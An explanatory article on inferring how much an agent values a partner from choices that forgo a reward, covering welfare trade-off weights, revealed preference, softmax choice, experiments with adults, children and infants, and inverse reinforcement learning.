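# Inferring values from choices that give up a reward

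## What it means to give up a reward

An agent gives up a reward when it takes fewer points or less money, food or time than it could have had. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers treat such choices as evidence of what the agent wants, reasoning that an agent must want whatever it gives up a reward to get. This reasoning holds only under certain assumptions about how the agent chooses. Under different assumptions, the same choice is evidence of kindness, obedience, a misread screen or a plan to get the points back later.

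### Ten points for twenty

For example, an agent (a person, an animal or a computer program) might face a single choice between keeping 10 points and giving them up so that a partner gets 20, and choose to give them up.

The *payoff* is the reward an observer can see and count, here the points. The agent may also care about other things. The *forgone reward* is the payoff the agent could have had but did not take, measured against its best available alternative. Here that is 10 points, but it would be 12 if a third button had given the agent 12. A *demonstration* is a record of what the agent faced and what it did. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which fixes the probability of each action in each situation. For example, an agent that tends to give in eight such cases out of ten has a policy that puts about 0.8 on giving. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation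 or action, and researchers use it to represent what the agent pursues. Observers see demonstrations and have to infer the policy from them. Inferring the reward function takes a further step.

The simplest reward function with room for the partner has one unknown in it. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, write a person's utility, the total by which she ranks her options, as:

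utility = own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

The *trade-off weight* λ is how much the agent values one unit of the partner's payoff relative to one unit of its own. Qi and colleagues call it a welfare tradeoff ratio, and Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, call it an altruism level. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the partner's payoff, at λ = 1 it values both payoffs equally, and below zero it will give up some of its own payoff to harm the partner.

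Keeping the points is worth 10 to the agent, and giving them up is worth 20λ. An agent that picks the option worth more gives up the points only if 20λ ≥ 10, so giving them up shows that λ is at least 0.5. It sets no upper limit, since a weight of 0.5 and a weight of 5 can lead to the same gift. Suppose the agent then refuses to give up 15 points for the same 20. Then 15 ≥ 20λ, so λ is at most 0.75. The two choices together put λ between 0.5 and 0.75, provided it did not change in between. More choices with different amounts narrow the interval, and Bayesian methods can turn a series of choices into a probability for each value of λ.

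A single refusal, like a single gift, is consistent with a wide range of values. In an example from Qi and colleagues, someone who won't hand over her coat on a cold night may value her own warmth slightly more than the other person's, or may want the other person to be cold.

The formula also relies on points being a fair measure of welfare. Ten points may add little to the welfare of an agent that already has thousands. Qi and colleagues assume that welfare rises linearly with money, but concede that this may not hold exactly. Researchers also disagree on how widely a single λ applies. Qi and colleagues measure λ toward a particular person, while Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent has the same λ in every group it joins.

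### A sacrifice by whose count

Suppose λ is 0.6. Giving is then worth 12 to the agent and keeping is worth 10, so by its own values the agent comes out 2 ahead and has sacrificed nothing. This seems paradoxical because the example began with an agent that gives something up, but it need not mean that altruism is only disguised selfishness.

The conclusion does not follow, because "sacrifice" refers only to the payoff that the observer counts, and the agent gives up 10 points of that. Utility includes everything that motivates the agent, including the partner's 20 points. An agent can therefore lose points and gain utility from the same choice, which is a sacrifice only in terms of points. In *Giving According to GARP*, an experiment on generosity among economics students, Andreoni and Miller (2002) ask whether unselfish behaviour is "self-interested", meaning whether some well-behaved preference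 ordering could have produced it. An agent that cared only about its partner's points could pass that test, so "self-interested" here describes how consistent the choices are, not what they aim at.

All of this assumes an agent that maximises its utility. One that pressed the wrong button has lost by its own lights too.

### Rival explanations

Concern for the partner is one explanation of the 10-point gift. There are four others, and a single gift cannot exclude any of them.

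The agent may be following a rule, such as "share when asked", without weighing the partner's gain. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, had participants move a circle across a screen while their starting money ran down, and told them that the rule was to wait at a red light. Nobody enforced the rule and waiting helped no one, but 55 to 70 per cent of participants in the baseline experiments obeyed. By following the rule, participants gave up 48 per cent of what they could have earned, compared with an average of 28 per cent in dictator games, in which one person decides how to split money with a passive stranger. An observer who took every forgone reward for kindness would misread these participants.

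The agent may also have given up the reward by mistake. Researchers have disagreed about this for years in public-goods games, where each player chooses how much to put into a common pot that benefits the whole group, though each would earn most by putting in nothing. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, argue that contributions fall over repeated rounds mainly because confused players learn how to earn more, and less because altruists lose patience with free riders. By contrast, *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that only 2.8 per cent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and that contributions were not spread evenly, as random choices would be.

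Neither check catches a player who is confidently wrong. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which every subject had to pass a quiz on the game's incentives before playing. Afterwards, 74 per cent answered incorrectly when asked whether the contribution that earns a player most depends on what the others contribute, which it does not. A player who gives because she thinks it will lead others to give in the same round is acting on a false belief, not choosing at random.

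The agent may also expect a return, either from the partner or from onlookers who will think better of it. *Modelling collective action to change social norms around domestic violence* separates reciprocal altruism, in which people do favours expecting favours in return, from empathetic altruism, in which they help to the degree that they expect the help to relieve suffering. A person could give the same gift for either reason.

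Finally, the observer may have missed a drawback or a benefit. Keeping the points may have meant filling in a tedious form. Or the partner may be the agent's sister, in a household that pools its winnings. The agent would then have traded 10 points for a share of 20, and given up little.

Qi and colleagues list social norms, reputation and direct concern for others' well-being among the motives behind such choices, and they define the welfare tradeoff ratio, λ, as the direction and size of the motives' sum. A high λ in their sense predicts generosity but does not show which motives produced it.

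### Revealed preference

Economists can set motives aside by defining preference in terms of choice. Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). An agent that picks A when it could have had B reveals a preference for A over B, whatever its motives. The definition gets its content from requiring consistency. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, an agent whose choice has revealed a preference for A over B must not reveal the opposite preference by another choice. The agent in the example breaks the axiom if it gives today and keeps tomorrow when the two options are the same.

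Andreoni and Miller tested whether giving satisfies the revealed-preference axioms by asking 176 students to divide tokens with an anonymous other student at several exchange rates. In one problem, students had 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points to the recipient, and they gave away 19.4 tokens on average. Only 18 students violated any of the axioms, and all but 3 of them did so only slightly. The test could detect inconsistent choices, since 78 per cent of simulated random choosers failed it on the eight problems that most students faced.

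So almost everyone's choices fit some utility function, but often not the one with a fixed λ. About 14 per cent of the students always made the two payoffs equal. This means passing 20 of the 60 tokens at the rate just described, and 40 when a token is worth 2 points kept and 1 point passed. These students pass more tokens when they must give up more points for each point the other person receives, and no fixed λ produces that pattern. A trade-off weight summarizes choices near a given exchange rate, and an observer should be cautious about applying it to very different rates.

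Most economists did not fully accept Samuelson's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view in economics and psychology now appears to be that a preference is a mental ranking and that choices are evidence of it. The economist Amartya Sen went further and criticised the practice of inferring preferences from choices.

### Softmax choice

The weak axiom and the bounds on λ have no room for slips. Real agents vary: the same person, facing the same two buttons, may give on Monday and keep on Tuesday. The usual remedy is *softmax choice*, the assumption that an agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). For the 10-for-20 choice this gives:

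P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (20λ − 10)))

The *consistency parameter* β sets how closely the agent's choices follow its utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that choice is random at β = 0 and that picking the best option approaches certainty as β grows without limit. With λ = 0.6, the agent gives half the time at β = 0, 73 per cent of the time at β = 0.5 and 98 per cent at β = 2. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) relates β to how far a person will settle for "good enough". Such a person accepts some expected shortfall from the best option, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

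A gift is weaker evidence of generosity when an agent chooses by softmax. Suppose an agent can give up 10 points so that its partner gains 20. An agent with λ = 0.4 should keep its points, but at β = 0.5 it gives 27 per cent of the time. An agent with λ = 0, which is indifferent to its partner, also gives 27 per cent of the time if its β is 0.1. Repeating this choice any number of times would not distinguish the two agents, but changing the number of points they give up would. If they have to give up 15 points for the same 20, the first gives about 3 per cent of the time and the second about 18 per cent.

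*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) lists three independent precedents for this formula: an axiom that Duncan Luce published in 1959, Daniel McFadden's 1974 model of choice under random variation in utility, and the Boltzmann distribution in physics. Luce's axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the odds of choosing one option over another not depend on which other options are available. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) explains how the exponential follows. If the odds of A over B depend only on the difference in their utilities, then adding differences must multiply odds, because the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. Among increasing functions, only exponentials have this property.

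The argument needs at least three options. With two, as Pitis notes, any increasing function of the difference would satisfy the axiom, so the 10-for-20 choice alone gives no reason to prefer softmax. The axiom also fails when options are near-copies of each other. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.5 gives half the time, and we add a second, identical "give" button. Softmax now assigns each of the three buttons a probability of one third, which raises the chance of giving to two thirds, though nothing the agent could care about has changed. Pitis defends the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, not as a description of how people choose. For people, softmax is a convenient approximation, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that inferring their values accurately will require richer models of people's limits.

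### What an observer might want to know

An observer who only wants to predict an agent's next choice in the same situation can count its past choices, without knowing the reasons for them. If the agent gave up the reward in 80 of 100 such cases, the observer can forecast an 80 per cent chance that it will do so again.

Predicting what the agent will do once conditions change is harder, because explanations that agree on the original choice then imply different behavior. The table below shows whether the agent would still press "give" under one version of each explanation.

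| Why the agent gave | The 20 points now go to nobody | No one will know, and the choice never recurs | Someone explains the buttons again |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about the partner | Stops | Goes on | Goes on |
| It has a rule: press "give" when asked | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on |
| It took "give" for "keep" | Goes on | Goes on | Stops |
| It expects the partner to repay | Stops | Stops | Goes on |
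| Keeping means filling in a tedious form | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on |

The rule and the tedious form have identical rows. The observer would have to remove the form to tell them apart, and would only think to do so after suspecting that the form mattered.

A fitted reward function can carry over to new conditions. Andreoni and Miller estimated utility functions from their students' choices and report that these could characterise the outcomes of other studies. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, likewise hope that the function will carry over. But the function can also fail badly. Villin and Dimitrakakis found that when a learner does not separate what an agent wants for itself from its concern for others, using the inferred function to build a more altruistic version of the agent can produce adversarial behaviour instead.

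An observer who can predict an agent's choices may still ask what the agent values, meaning what it cares about for its own sake. An agent that expects repayment wants points for itself, and its partner's 20 points are a means to getting them. Under Samuelson's 1938 proposal, little is left to ask once an observer can predict every choice. But if a preference is a mental ranking, the question stays open, because two agents could choose alike in every situation anyone manages to set up and still want different things.

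## Estimating a trade-off weight from single choices

An observer who knows how much an agent gave up and how much its partner gained from it can estimate λ, the weight the agent places on the partner's payoff. The simplest way is to vary how much the agent must give up to provide the same gain until its choice changes.

### Switch points

Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others*, used this method with students in the United States and Argentina. In one series of ten choices, a student chose between money for herself and $75 for her closest friend. The amount for herself fell from $109 to $4 in steps of $15. In the last two choices, the alternative to her friend getting $75 was losing $11 or $26 herself, which she would choose only if she was willing to pay to keep the money from her friend.

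Suppose a student takes the money when offered $49 or more, and lets her friend have the $75 when offered $34 or less. Her trade-off weight, λ, then lies between 34/75 and 49/75, or about 0.45 and 0.65, and Delton and colleagues record the midpoint, 0.55. If a student gives every time, she has no switch point, and her λ could be anything above the highest ratio in the series. Delton and colleagues assign her the next value in the sequence, 1.55, and check that their main results hold without such students.

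The method assumes that each person has a single switch point, keeping the money whenever their own amount is above it and giving whenever it is below. Someone who passes up $49, takes $64 and then passes up $79 has no λ that fits all three choices. Only 11 of the 1,024 ways to answer ten questions fit this pattern, including always keeping and always giving, so a student answering at random would be perfectly consistent about 1 per cent of the time. The American students were perfectly consistent in 83 to 88 per cent of series and the Argentine students in about 69 per cent. Shuffling the questions made little difference, so the students were not just reading down a list and stopping at a convenient place.

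Delton and colleagues also tested 73 Shuar, who live by foraging and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon and mostly had little or no training in mathematics. They answered 15 shuffled questions about each of three people, and between 25 and 41 per cent of their series were perfectly consistent, compared with 0.05 per cent for random answers. Some of them always gave or always kept, which could also mean they were not following the questions. Leaving them out lowers the figures to between 15 and 22 per cent, still far above chance.

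On average, the American students had a λ of 0.62 for a friend and 0.34 for an acquaintance, so they would give up as much as $6.20 for a friend to get $10 but only $3.40 for an acquaintance to get the same amount. The Argentine averages were 0.75 for a friend and 0.50 for an acquaintance. The Shuar averaged about 0.45 whether the other person was a friend, an acquaintance or a sibling.

Delton and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the mind computes a precise weight for each person. But it only shows that people have a stable threshold, which could arise in other ways. A student who follows the rule "give if it costs me less than half of what my friend gets" would be perfectly consistent without weighing anyone's welfare. The choices were also hypothetical, although Delton and colleagues cite research in which Americans chose similarly for real money.

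### A single setting on a slider

Finding a switch point takes many questions, because each answer shows only which side of one threshold a person is on. Qi and colleagues calculate that if λ could be anywhere from −2 to 3, an observer would need 9 two-way choices to estimate it to within 0.5 and 49 to within 0.1.

A third option helps. Suppose Alice can have $5 with nothing for Bob, or nothing with $10 for Bob, or $5 each. She takes the first if her λ is below 0, the second if it is above 1, and the equal split if it is in between. One answer has done the work of two. Qi and colleagues extended this idea until the options formed a continuous curve, and put the curve on a slider, which they call the Lambda Slider. In their first experiment, a slider position x between −2 and 2 gave these payoffs:

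own payoff = 70 − 11.25x²

partner's payoff = 50 + 22.5x

| Slider position x | Own payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 58.75 | 27.5 |
| 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| 1 | 58.75 | 72.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 95 |

As the slider moves right from zero, the partner's payoff rises at a steady rate, while the participant's own payoff falls increasingly fast. At position x, the participant gives up x points for each additional point the partner gains. A participant who values the partner's points half as much as her own will therefore keep moving right until x reaches 0.5. Substituting the two payoffs into the utility formula, own payoff + λ × partner's payoff, leads to the same result. It gives −11.25(x − λ)² plus terms that do not depend on x, so utility is highest where x equals λ. Left of zero, the participant gives up points to lower the partner's payoff, as someone with a negative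 λ would want to.

Qi and colleagues asked participants to name ten people they knew, from family members to adversaries, and to divide hypothetical points with them. Thirty participants passed the attention checks. When they set the slider twice for the same person, the two settings correlated at 0.86. An established measure that combines six answers was more reliable, at 0.95, but they calculate that the average of three slider settings would be about as reliable. The average λ was 0.86 toward the person closest to the participant and −0.86 toward the most distant, so participants would on average give up almost one point to take a point away from the person they felt least close to.

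Participants might have ignored the payoffs and treated the slider as a scale from "very mean" to "very nice". To test this, Qi and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 16 participants, in which they changed the range of λ the slider covered. Someone using the slider as a niceness scale would leave the handle in the same place, whereas someone with a fixed λ would move it to keep the same λ. The results strongly favoured a fixed λ.

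A third experiment tested whether the slider predicts what people do with real money. Participants set it for a named victim of the 2023 Maui wildfires and later divided $2 between themselves and a relief fund. The correlation between their λ and their donation was 0.45 on the main version of the slider. This is about as high as the correlation for the six-answer measure in an earlier study of a dictator game, but it leaves about four fifths of the variation in donations unexplained.

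None of these correlations would reveal an error that pushes everyone's answer in the same direction, and Qi and colleagues found one. Many participants chose the position where both people got the same amount. To see how much this mattered, they used one slider on which the participant always got more than the other person and another on which the participant always got less. The same participants, deciding about the same people, had an average setting of 1.04 on the first slider and 0.08 on the second. The first slider alone would suggest that participants valued others as much as themselves, and the second alone would suggest that they hardly cared about them.

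Qi and colleagues account for this by subtracting from utility a penalty of κ times the gap between the two payoffs, where κ measures how much the person dislikes inequality. When the participant is ahead, moving right also closes the gap, so she goes further than she would based on λ alone, to (λ + κ)/(1 − κ). When she is behind, moving right widens the gap, so she stops earlier, at (λ − κ)/(1 + κ). Two settings are enough to solve for λ and κ. A person who chose 1.04 when ahead and 0.08 when behind would have a λ of about 0.41 and a κ of about 0.31. The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment who always equalised payoffs would be an extreme case.

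### Weighing a gift by its cost

Outside a laboratory, an observer rarely controls which choices an agent faces, and she may see only a single gift at a single price. She can still use Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising beliefs in light of new evidence, to learn about λ from that choice. For each possible λ, she multiplies the probability she gave it beforehand by the probability that an agent with that λ would have made the choice she saw. She then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

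Suppose λ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the observer thinks all three equally likely, and the agent follows softmax choice with β = 0.5. The agent gives up 4 points so that its partner gets 10. For an agent with λ = 0, giving is 4 points worse than keeping, so the probability of giving is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 12 per cent. For λ = 0.5, giving is 1 point better, and the probability rises to 62 per cent. For λ = 1, giving is 6 points better, and the probability is 95 per cent. The table shows what the observer should believe after this gift, and after one in which the agent gives up only 1 point.

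| λ | Chance of giving at cost 4 | Belief after a gift at cost 4 | Chance of giving at cost 1 | Belief after a gift at cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.07 | 38% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.37 | 88% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.56 | 99% | 0.44 |

The gift that takes more points from the giver is stronger evidence of concern, although the partner gets 10 points either way. When giving means losing only 1 point, even an agent that cares nothing for its partner gives 38 per cent of the time, so a gift does little to distinguish that agent from ones that care.

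For refusals the order reverses, and refusing the smaller sacrifice is stronger evidence. If the agent refuses to give up 4 points, the observer's belief in λ = 0 rises from 0.33 to 0.67. If it refuses to give up 1 point, her belief rises to 0.83. A moderately generous agent might well keep 4 points, but refusing to give up 1 point so that someone else can have 10 is hard to explain unless the agent doesn't care.

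The observer can also predict choices involving sacrifices of a size she has never seen. Before seeing any choice, she would put the chance of the agent giving up 8 points for the same 10 at 31 per cent. She would raise this to 40 per cent after seeing the agent give up 1 point, or to 48 per cent after seeing it give up 4 points. An observer who only counted gifts could not distinguish these two cases, because each contains one gift.

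### How people judge a partner's choices

Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, tested in 2023 whether people make predictions of this kind. They recruited 200 Americans for two studies, half of them online and half of them university students. Each participant saw ten partners make two decisions each between taking some money and letting the participant have a different amount. The participant then estimated how likely each partner was to let her have $30 if it meant giving up each of five amounts, from $1.50 to $39. The money was hypothetical, and participants knew that a computer had generated the partners.

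Five partners gave both times and five took the money both times. Quillien and colleagues chose the amounts so that the generous partners all gave up a net $14 and delivered $125 to the participant (except one, who delivered $123 because of an addition error). The selfish partners all gained $60 and cost the participant $35. A participant who only added up her gains and losses would have had no reason to treat one generous partner differently from another.

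Quillien and colleagues compared participants' predictions with those of an "ideal observer", a model that updates its estimate of λ by Bayes' rule. The table gives the model's estimates for four of the partners and the decision in which the participant had about $30 at stake.

| Partner | Decision | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gave up $29 so that the participant got $29 | 1.53 |
| E | Gave up $5 so that the participant got $35 | 1.04 |
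| F | Took $50, and the participant missed $29 | 0.36 |
| J | Took $1, and the participant missed $35 | −0.49 |

Partner E's choices imply only that λ is above about 0.14, but the model's estimate is 1.04 because it also depends on the prior, the distribution of λ assumed before any choices are observed. Quillien and colleagues based the prior on what students in the second study expected of partners they had never observed. Its mean was 0.55 and its spread was wide, so high values of λ still had plenty of probability after the choices ruled out low ones.

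The model assumes that a partner misjudges the ratio between the two payoffs by a random amount, and gives if the ratio she perceives is below her λ. It uses this rule instead of a softmax. The two rules behave alike for small changes in the ratio, but they differ when the stakes grow. If λ is 0.6, an agent choosing by softmax is more likely to give up 100 points for 200 than 10 for 20, because the difference in utility is ten times larger. Under the ratio rule, the agent is equally likely to give in both cases.

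The average human prediction correlated with the model's at 0.98 in the first study and 0.99 in the second. For a typical individual in the first study, the correlation was 0.86. Participants avoided predictions close to 0 or 100 per cent, and their predictions differed somewhat more than the model's between partners who had given and partners who had taken.

A correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because anyone who expected generous partners to keep giving, and to give less when it cost more, would largely agree with the model. Quillien and colleagues therefore tested whether the model's estimates still predicted people's answers among partners with the same total wins and losses. They did in both studies, so participants were not relying on those totals.

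This leaves simpler explanations open. Participants could usually learn much from only one decision in each pair. Ranking the five generous partners by the ratio of the payoffs in that decision gives the same order as the full Bayesian calculation, and so does ranking the five selfish partners. A participant could therefore have ranked all ten as the model did by looking only at whether each partner had given or taken and at that ratio. Quillien and colleagues excluded 37 of the 100 online participants and 33 of the 100 students, mostly for failing attention checks, so the results describe people who were paying attention.

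Participants also rated how angry and how grateful they felt. They were angrier at selfish partners whose choices implied a lower λ, even though every selfish partner had cost them the same $35. A partner who takes $1 at that cost to you evidently provokes more anger than one who takes $50. Gratitude depended mostly on whether the partner had given at all, but many participants gave generous partners the highest possible rating, which left little room to see a difference.

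People also seem to know which choices are more informative. Quillien (2023), in *Rational information search in welfare-tradeoff cognition*, showed participants pairs of dilemmas that another person had faced and asked which decision they would most like to see. In studies of 216 and 300 people, participants on average picked the decision that a Bayesian model rated as more informative about how much the person valued them. In the worked example, the choice at cost 4 is more informative than the choice at cost 1 because the three possible agents differ more in how often they give at cost 4. At cost 1, all but the indifferent agent nearly always give.

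### When a larger gift suggests less concern

In all these experiments, participants knew how much the giver had given up. Horner, Btesh and colleagues concealed part of this information in *When giving more makes you look worse*. An actor drew a ball from a machine, received either $20 or $100 depending on its colour, and shared some of the money with the participant. In half the trials, participants saw which ball the actor had drawn, and in the rest they saw only how much money they got. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the actor cared about them.

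Horner and colleagues assume that each extra dollar matters less the more a person has, and represent this with logarithms:

utility = log(amount kept) + λ × log(amount given)

Leaving aside a constant that keeps the logarithm defined at zero, utility is highest when the amount given divided by the amount kept equals λ. Someone who gives $20 out of $100 therefore has a λ of 20/80, or 0.25. Giving $25 out of $100 implies a λ of 25/75, or about 0.33, and giving $15 out of $20 implies a λ of 15/5, or 3. If utility instead rose linearly with money, as in the Lambda Slider formula, an actor with λ below 1 would keep everything, one with λ above 1 would give everything, and partial gifts would have to be mistakes.

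Suppose that the participant receives $20 and does not know which ball the actor drew. The actor may be rich and have given a fifth of her money, or poor and have given all of it. A Bayesian observer estimates λ for each case and averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability of that case given the gift. If the observer assigns a λ of 2 to someone who gives away everything, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this actor was poor, the estimate is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.78. A gift of $25 can only come from a rich actor, who kept $75 of her $100, so the larger gift lowers the estimate to 0.33.

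Horner and colleagues analysed answers from 129 participants and found the same drop. When participants did not know how much the actor had, they rated a gift of $25 as showing less concern than a gift of $20, a small but statistically reliable difference. When they did know, their ratings rose with the size of the gift, without a drop. Across all 48 combinations of conditions, the average ratings correlated at 0.96 with the model's predictions.

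The model fitted better than two alternatives in which the rating rises with the number of dollars received, but neither alternative can produce a drop, so outperforming them was easy. Horner and colleagues also switched from linear to logarithmic utility after seeing the data, because their preregistered linear version fitted less well. The drop does not depend on how well the model fits, and it is hard to explain unless participants were thinking about what the actor had left.

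Participants departed from Bayes' rule in one respect. Horner and colleagues told some of them that 80 per cent of the balls were worth $20, and others that 80 per cent were worth $100. A Bayesian observer who gets $15 should think better of the actor in the first group, where the actor is probably poor. But participants' ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. According to the fitted model, they treated a 20 per cent chance that the actor was rich as if it were 41 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance as if it were 61 per cent. So people seem to consider both possibilities but weight them almost equally whatever the odds. Horner and colleagues add that larger gifts will not generally look worse. Larger gifts can look worse here because an actor could have only one of two amounts, so a few extra dollars reveal which one it was.

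### Infants and children

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) found that infants can already reason about costs in a simple way, before they could have learned to do so through years of experience with money and favours. The infants watched an agent reach two goals equally often, but at different costs. They then expected the agent to prefer the goal it had reached through costlier actions. They could not have formed this expectation by counting how often the agent reached each goal.

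An infant might instead have learned to connect one goal with a striking feature of the scene, such as a high obstacle. Liu and colleagues ran three experiments that conveyed how difficult an action was through the height, width or slope of what lay in the agent's path, and got the same result each time. They suggest that infants represent something more abstract that all three have in common, such as the force an action takes. Researchers usually infer what infants expect from how long they look at an event, which is less direct evidence than an adult's stated prediction. The results also concern which of two goals an agent prefers, and don't show that infants estimate how much one person cares about another.

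Quillien describes work by Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2015) in which somewhat older children saw two agents fail to help someone. One agent was less competent, so helping would have been harder for it, and children tended to judge that agent nicer. Likewise, in the worked example, refusing to give up 4 points counts less against an agent than refusing to give up 1. A child who judged agents only by what they did for others would have rated the two the same, since neither helped.

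Jara-Ettinger and other psychologists explain such findings with the *naive utility calculus*: from early childhood, people assume that others act to get the most reward for the least cost. An agent that climbs a steep slope to reach a toy must value the toy more than the effort of the climb, and one that turns back presumably does not. The calculus is "naive" because it is people's everyday theory of how others choose, which may not be accurate. The same reasoning applies to generosity if the observer counts another person's welfare among the possible rewards.

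That step is natural for adults too, since the models that fitted their judgments treat a partner as maximising a utility that includes λ. But it has so far been tested on a fairly narrow range of people. The participants in the studies by Quillien and colleagues were all in the United States, and those in the experiment by Horner and colleagues were in the United States or Britain. Quillien and colleagues expect people elsewhere to reason in the same way, mainly because earlier research found that people in different cultures make these trade-offs and respond to being undervalued in similar ways, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested this prediction.

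### What an observer has to know

Estimating λ requires knowing the stakes as the agent understood them. Quillien and colleagues give the example of a host who serves you a dish containing an ingredient you are allergic to. This choice implies a low λ if the host does not care about you, but not if the host forgot about the allergy or never knew of it.

The observer also needs to know what else the agent could have done. In an example from Quillien, a friend gives you an expensive concert ticket for your birthday, and you notice that she has a conference on the same day. The ticket is worth the same to you whether she bought it for you or bought it for herself and then found that she couldn't go. But she gave up a good deal of money in the first case and very little in the second, when she couldn't have used the ticket anyway.

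Finally, the observer needs a rule that connects λ to choices. The worked example assumed that β was 0.5, and the result depends considerably on that value. After the gift at cost 4, the observer's probability that the agent cares nothing for its partner is 0.07. If β were 0.1, the same gift would leave that probability at 0.26, because an agent that erratic gives fairly often whatever its λ. If β were 2, the probability would fall almost to zero, but the observer could barely tell λ = 0.5 from λ = 1, because agents with either value would nearly always give at that cost.

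Quillien and colleagues estimated the amount of randomness from an earlier group of people playing the same game, and held it fixed. They note that an observer could instead learn it along with λ by watching the same partner for longer. But λ would have to stay the same from one choice to the next, and it may not if, for instance, the partner is more generous when others are watching. The observer would also need the right formula for utility. If the partner dislikes inequality, an observer who leaves κ out of the formula would get the partner's λ wrong, even if the partner's choices were perfectly consistent.

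## Inverse reinforcement learning compared with imitation and preference questions

Quillien's participants saw each partner give up money in a single decision, with both payoffs stated. Outside experiments like this, an agent often gives up a reward over a series of actions, none of which looks like a sacrifice on its own. A driver who avoids the road past a school may lose a few seconds at each of several turns. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from whole sequences of actions. Other methods copy the behaviour without inferring a reward, or ask people what they prefer.

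### A game with a detour

Suppose a player has to walk from a fork to an exit and loses 1 point with every step. The direct path takes 4 steps. The longer path takes 7 steps and passes a lever that sends a partner 10 points, so the player gives up 3 points to share. One hundred people play the game once each, and 20 of them take the longer path.

Researchers describe such a setting as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states (here, the places where the player can stand), a set of actions, and a probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. It also has a reward function and usually a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the player got there. In this game every step succeeds and γ is 1.

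In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the program looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the programmer instead supplies demonstrations and the rest of the MDP, and the program looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. In the game, the unknown part of the reward function is w, the number of points that sharing is worth to the player. If she shares only because she cares about her partner's 10 points, w is 10λ.

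The first step loses the player 1 point on either path, so the sacrifice appears only in the total reward still to come. The *Q-value* of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. At the fork, the direct path has a Q-value of −4 and the detour has a Q-value of w − 7. The detour's Q-value is higher by w − 3, so a player who maximises her reward takes the detour only if sharing is worth at least 3 points to her.

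### The all-zero reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the demonstrated policy was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. An introduction to the field, The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, gives their answer for an MDP with a finite number of states. If a₁ is the action the expert takes in each state, then every other action a must satisfy:

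(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action a, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ gives the total discounted reward an agent would collect from each state by following the expert. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those reached by any other action.

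A reward function that is zero everywhere always meets this condition, because both sides are then zero. An agent with this reward function has no reason to prefer one policy to another, so every policy is optimal.

Ng and Russell excluded such solutions by favouring reward functions that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, and by favouring small rewards that are zero in most states. Both criteria are reasonable, but neither comes from the demonstrations. The 80 players who took the direct path show only that w is at most 3. The first criterion favours the lowest w allowed, because that makes the detour worst compared with the direct path, and a strong enough preference for small rewards moves w back to zero. Either way, the learner would predict that none of the 80 would give up 1 point to share, though any of them with a w of 2 would.

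The 20 players who shared have a w of at least 3. If the learner treats all 100 players as one agent that always chooses optimally, w must be exactly 3, unless the agent doesn't care about points either. The Gradient reports that Ng and Russell saw suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research.

### Bayesian IRL

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of searching for the single best one. The learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, as the observer of a single gift did for λ. It assumes that the demonstrator's choices follow a softmax rule, with each action's Q-value as its utility.

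In the game, this gives:

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (w − 3)))

If β is 1, the value of w that best fits 20 detours in 100 is 3 + ln(20/80), or about 1.61. With a flat prior, w lies between about 1.1 and 2.1 with 95 per cent probability.

The all-zero reward is no longer a problem here. A player who cared about neither points nor sharing would take each path half the time, and the observed choices are more than 200 million times as probable under a w of 1.61 as under that assumption. But the prior still matters when the demonstrations are uninformative. If none of the 100 players had shared, a w of −5 would fit the data about as well as a w of −50, and the choice between them would depend on the prior.

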